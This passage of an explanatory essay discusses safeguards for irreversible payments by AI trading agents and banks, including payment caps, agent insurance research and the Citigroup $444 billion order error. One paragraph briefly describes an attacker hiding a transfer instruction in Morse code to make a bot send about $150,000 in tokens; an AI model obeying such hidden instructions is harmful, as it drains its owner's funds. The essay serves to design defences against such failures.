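Subtracting the old balance from the new one would have shown how many tokens the agent had actually bought. Pash mentions checking the balance before and after a transaction. This check would correct the agent's mistake instead of just blocking the transfer, but it wouldn't protect against a decimal error made later.

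Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, point out that a program can check a payment cap or a list of approved recipients without determining what the agent intended. A recipient list would have stopped this transfer, but it would also have blocked every tip to a stranger. Such checks also work when someone deceives an agent. They describe an attacker who hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and got a bot to send him tokens worth about $150,000. A cap below that amount would have blocked the transfer.

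Several companies began offering trading agents to ordinary investors in 2026, with different protections. According to Finder, Coinbase lets customers limit an agent's capital and the size of each trade. Robinhood gives the agent a separately funded account and notifies the customer of each trade, but a notification sent after a trade can't stop it. A separate account limits the loss to what is in it, but it can hold more than its owner put in. Pash's agent lost tokens that he had never put in its wallet. All five platforms Finder reviewed leave the customer with the risk of a bad trade. In June, two members of the US Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits and trade approval (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

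### Payments that nobody can reverse

Only the recipient could have returned the LOBSTAR tokens, and he sold them within 15 minutes. Banks can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, but Swift, which carries payment messages between them, warns in *Payment operational issues* that they have less time to do so as payments get faster.

The confidence threshold for acting on a cheque reading without review is 1 − R/E, where R is the cost of a review and E is the cost of an error. If the bank recovers a share r of the money it sends by mistake, the cost of an error falls to (1 − r)E and the threshold becomes 1 − R/((1 − r)E). With a $0.50 review and a $5,000 error, a bank that recovers 98% of the money can act without review at a confidence of 0.995, while a bank that recovers nothing needs 0.9999. Irreversible payments therefore need a check beforehand in many more doubtful cases.

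Insurance can compensate the owner but doesn't undo the transfer. In Hua and colleagues' scheme, the company that provides an agent deposits money and promises, for example, that no payment will exceed a set amount. If a customer reports a violation and the recorded actions confirm it, the customer receives a fixed sum from the deposit. In tests, the scheme detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in conversation. Payments are easier to check because the amount and recipient are usually separate values. A program that can check them afterwards could generally check them before the money leaves.

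### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Banks were placing orders far above the intended size long before they had AI agents. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

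The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't notice the error. The trader checked one field on the screen that normally shows the basket's value. That field multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the expected 58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

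A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. The next window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
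| Stopped by limits that the trader couldn't override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system, partly because of closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the orders 14 minutes later. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The trading software limited the damage because it was spreading the sales over the day, and it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. This schedule left time to cancel the rest, whereas Lobstar Wilde had no such delay because it sent everything in a single transaction.

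The people who monitored trading didn't stop the sale. One team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. Another raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. In 2024 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

### Hard limits and warnings

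The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes hard blocks, which an individual trader can't override, from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. Of the 711 messages, 65 concerned hard blocks and 646 were warnings that the trader dismissed all at once with a single click. Doctors also dismiss many drug alerts, but they have to respond to each one separately.

The most relevant warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Where it should have shown the basket's total value, which the bank called the "wave notional," it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The lack of market data had spoiled both the value the trader checked and the warning that should have exposed the error. When a plausibility check can't calculate its result, the software should hold the transaction instead of just issuing another warning.

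Instead of showing 711 messages, the software could have asked the trader a single question, the intended value of the basket, and required a typed answer. An answer of $58 million wouldn't have matched $444 billion, so the software could have stopped the order. The final window did show a single total, but the trader only had to click "OK", which is easy to do without reading.

The existing hard blocks were too loose. They applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so hundreds of huge orders fell below them. London had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA says such a limit would have prevented the incident. Within two weeks, the bank added one in London and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

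A $4 billion limit is still 69 times the sale the trader intended. If the trader had added a zero and entered $580 million, the basket would have stayed under the new limit and triggered only the $100 million warning. A bank needs both hard limits for absurd amounts and warnings for unusual ones, and the warnings work only if they are rare enough for traders to read them.

### When the large transaction is genuine

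In a financial market, even a short delay to confirm an order can be expensive. The PRA describes how, in 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. Both orders were genuine, but the exchange rejected them because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Nobody had planned for genuine orders above the limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through before the market closed, but the matching sale didn't. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

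Staff also tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised this to 15%. They didn't review it again until after the 2022 incident, in which the looser setting allowed more of the mistaken orders to continue. In another part of the business, traders changed a maximum-size limit 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, so it offered little more protection than a warning. The PRA doesn't give the traders' reasons.

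The value of a hard limit depends on how often the transactions it stops are mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 orders above a limit is an error that would cost $48 million. Stopping an order then prevents an average loss of $48,000, so the limit is worth having unless delaying a genuine order costs more than that. For Pash's agent, a $1,000 cap on gifts would have blocked few intended gifts, because its tips and prizes were usually $300 to $500. The same cap on trades would have made it hard to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Trades and gifts need separate limits because a trade, unlike a gift, brings back something of roughly equal value.

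A second person can have the power to approve genuine transactions above the limit. Swift gives an example in which an operator enters $1,000,000 instead of $100,000 and a colleague approves the payment without noticing. The colleague would be more likely to catch the extra zero if the software hid the first entry and made him type the amount from the customer's original request. A mismatch would then block the payment even if neither was paying much attention.
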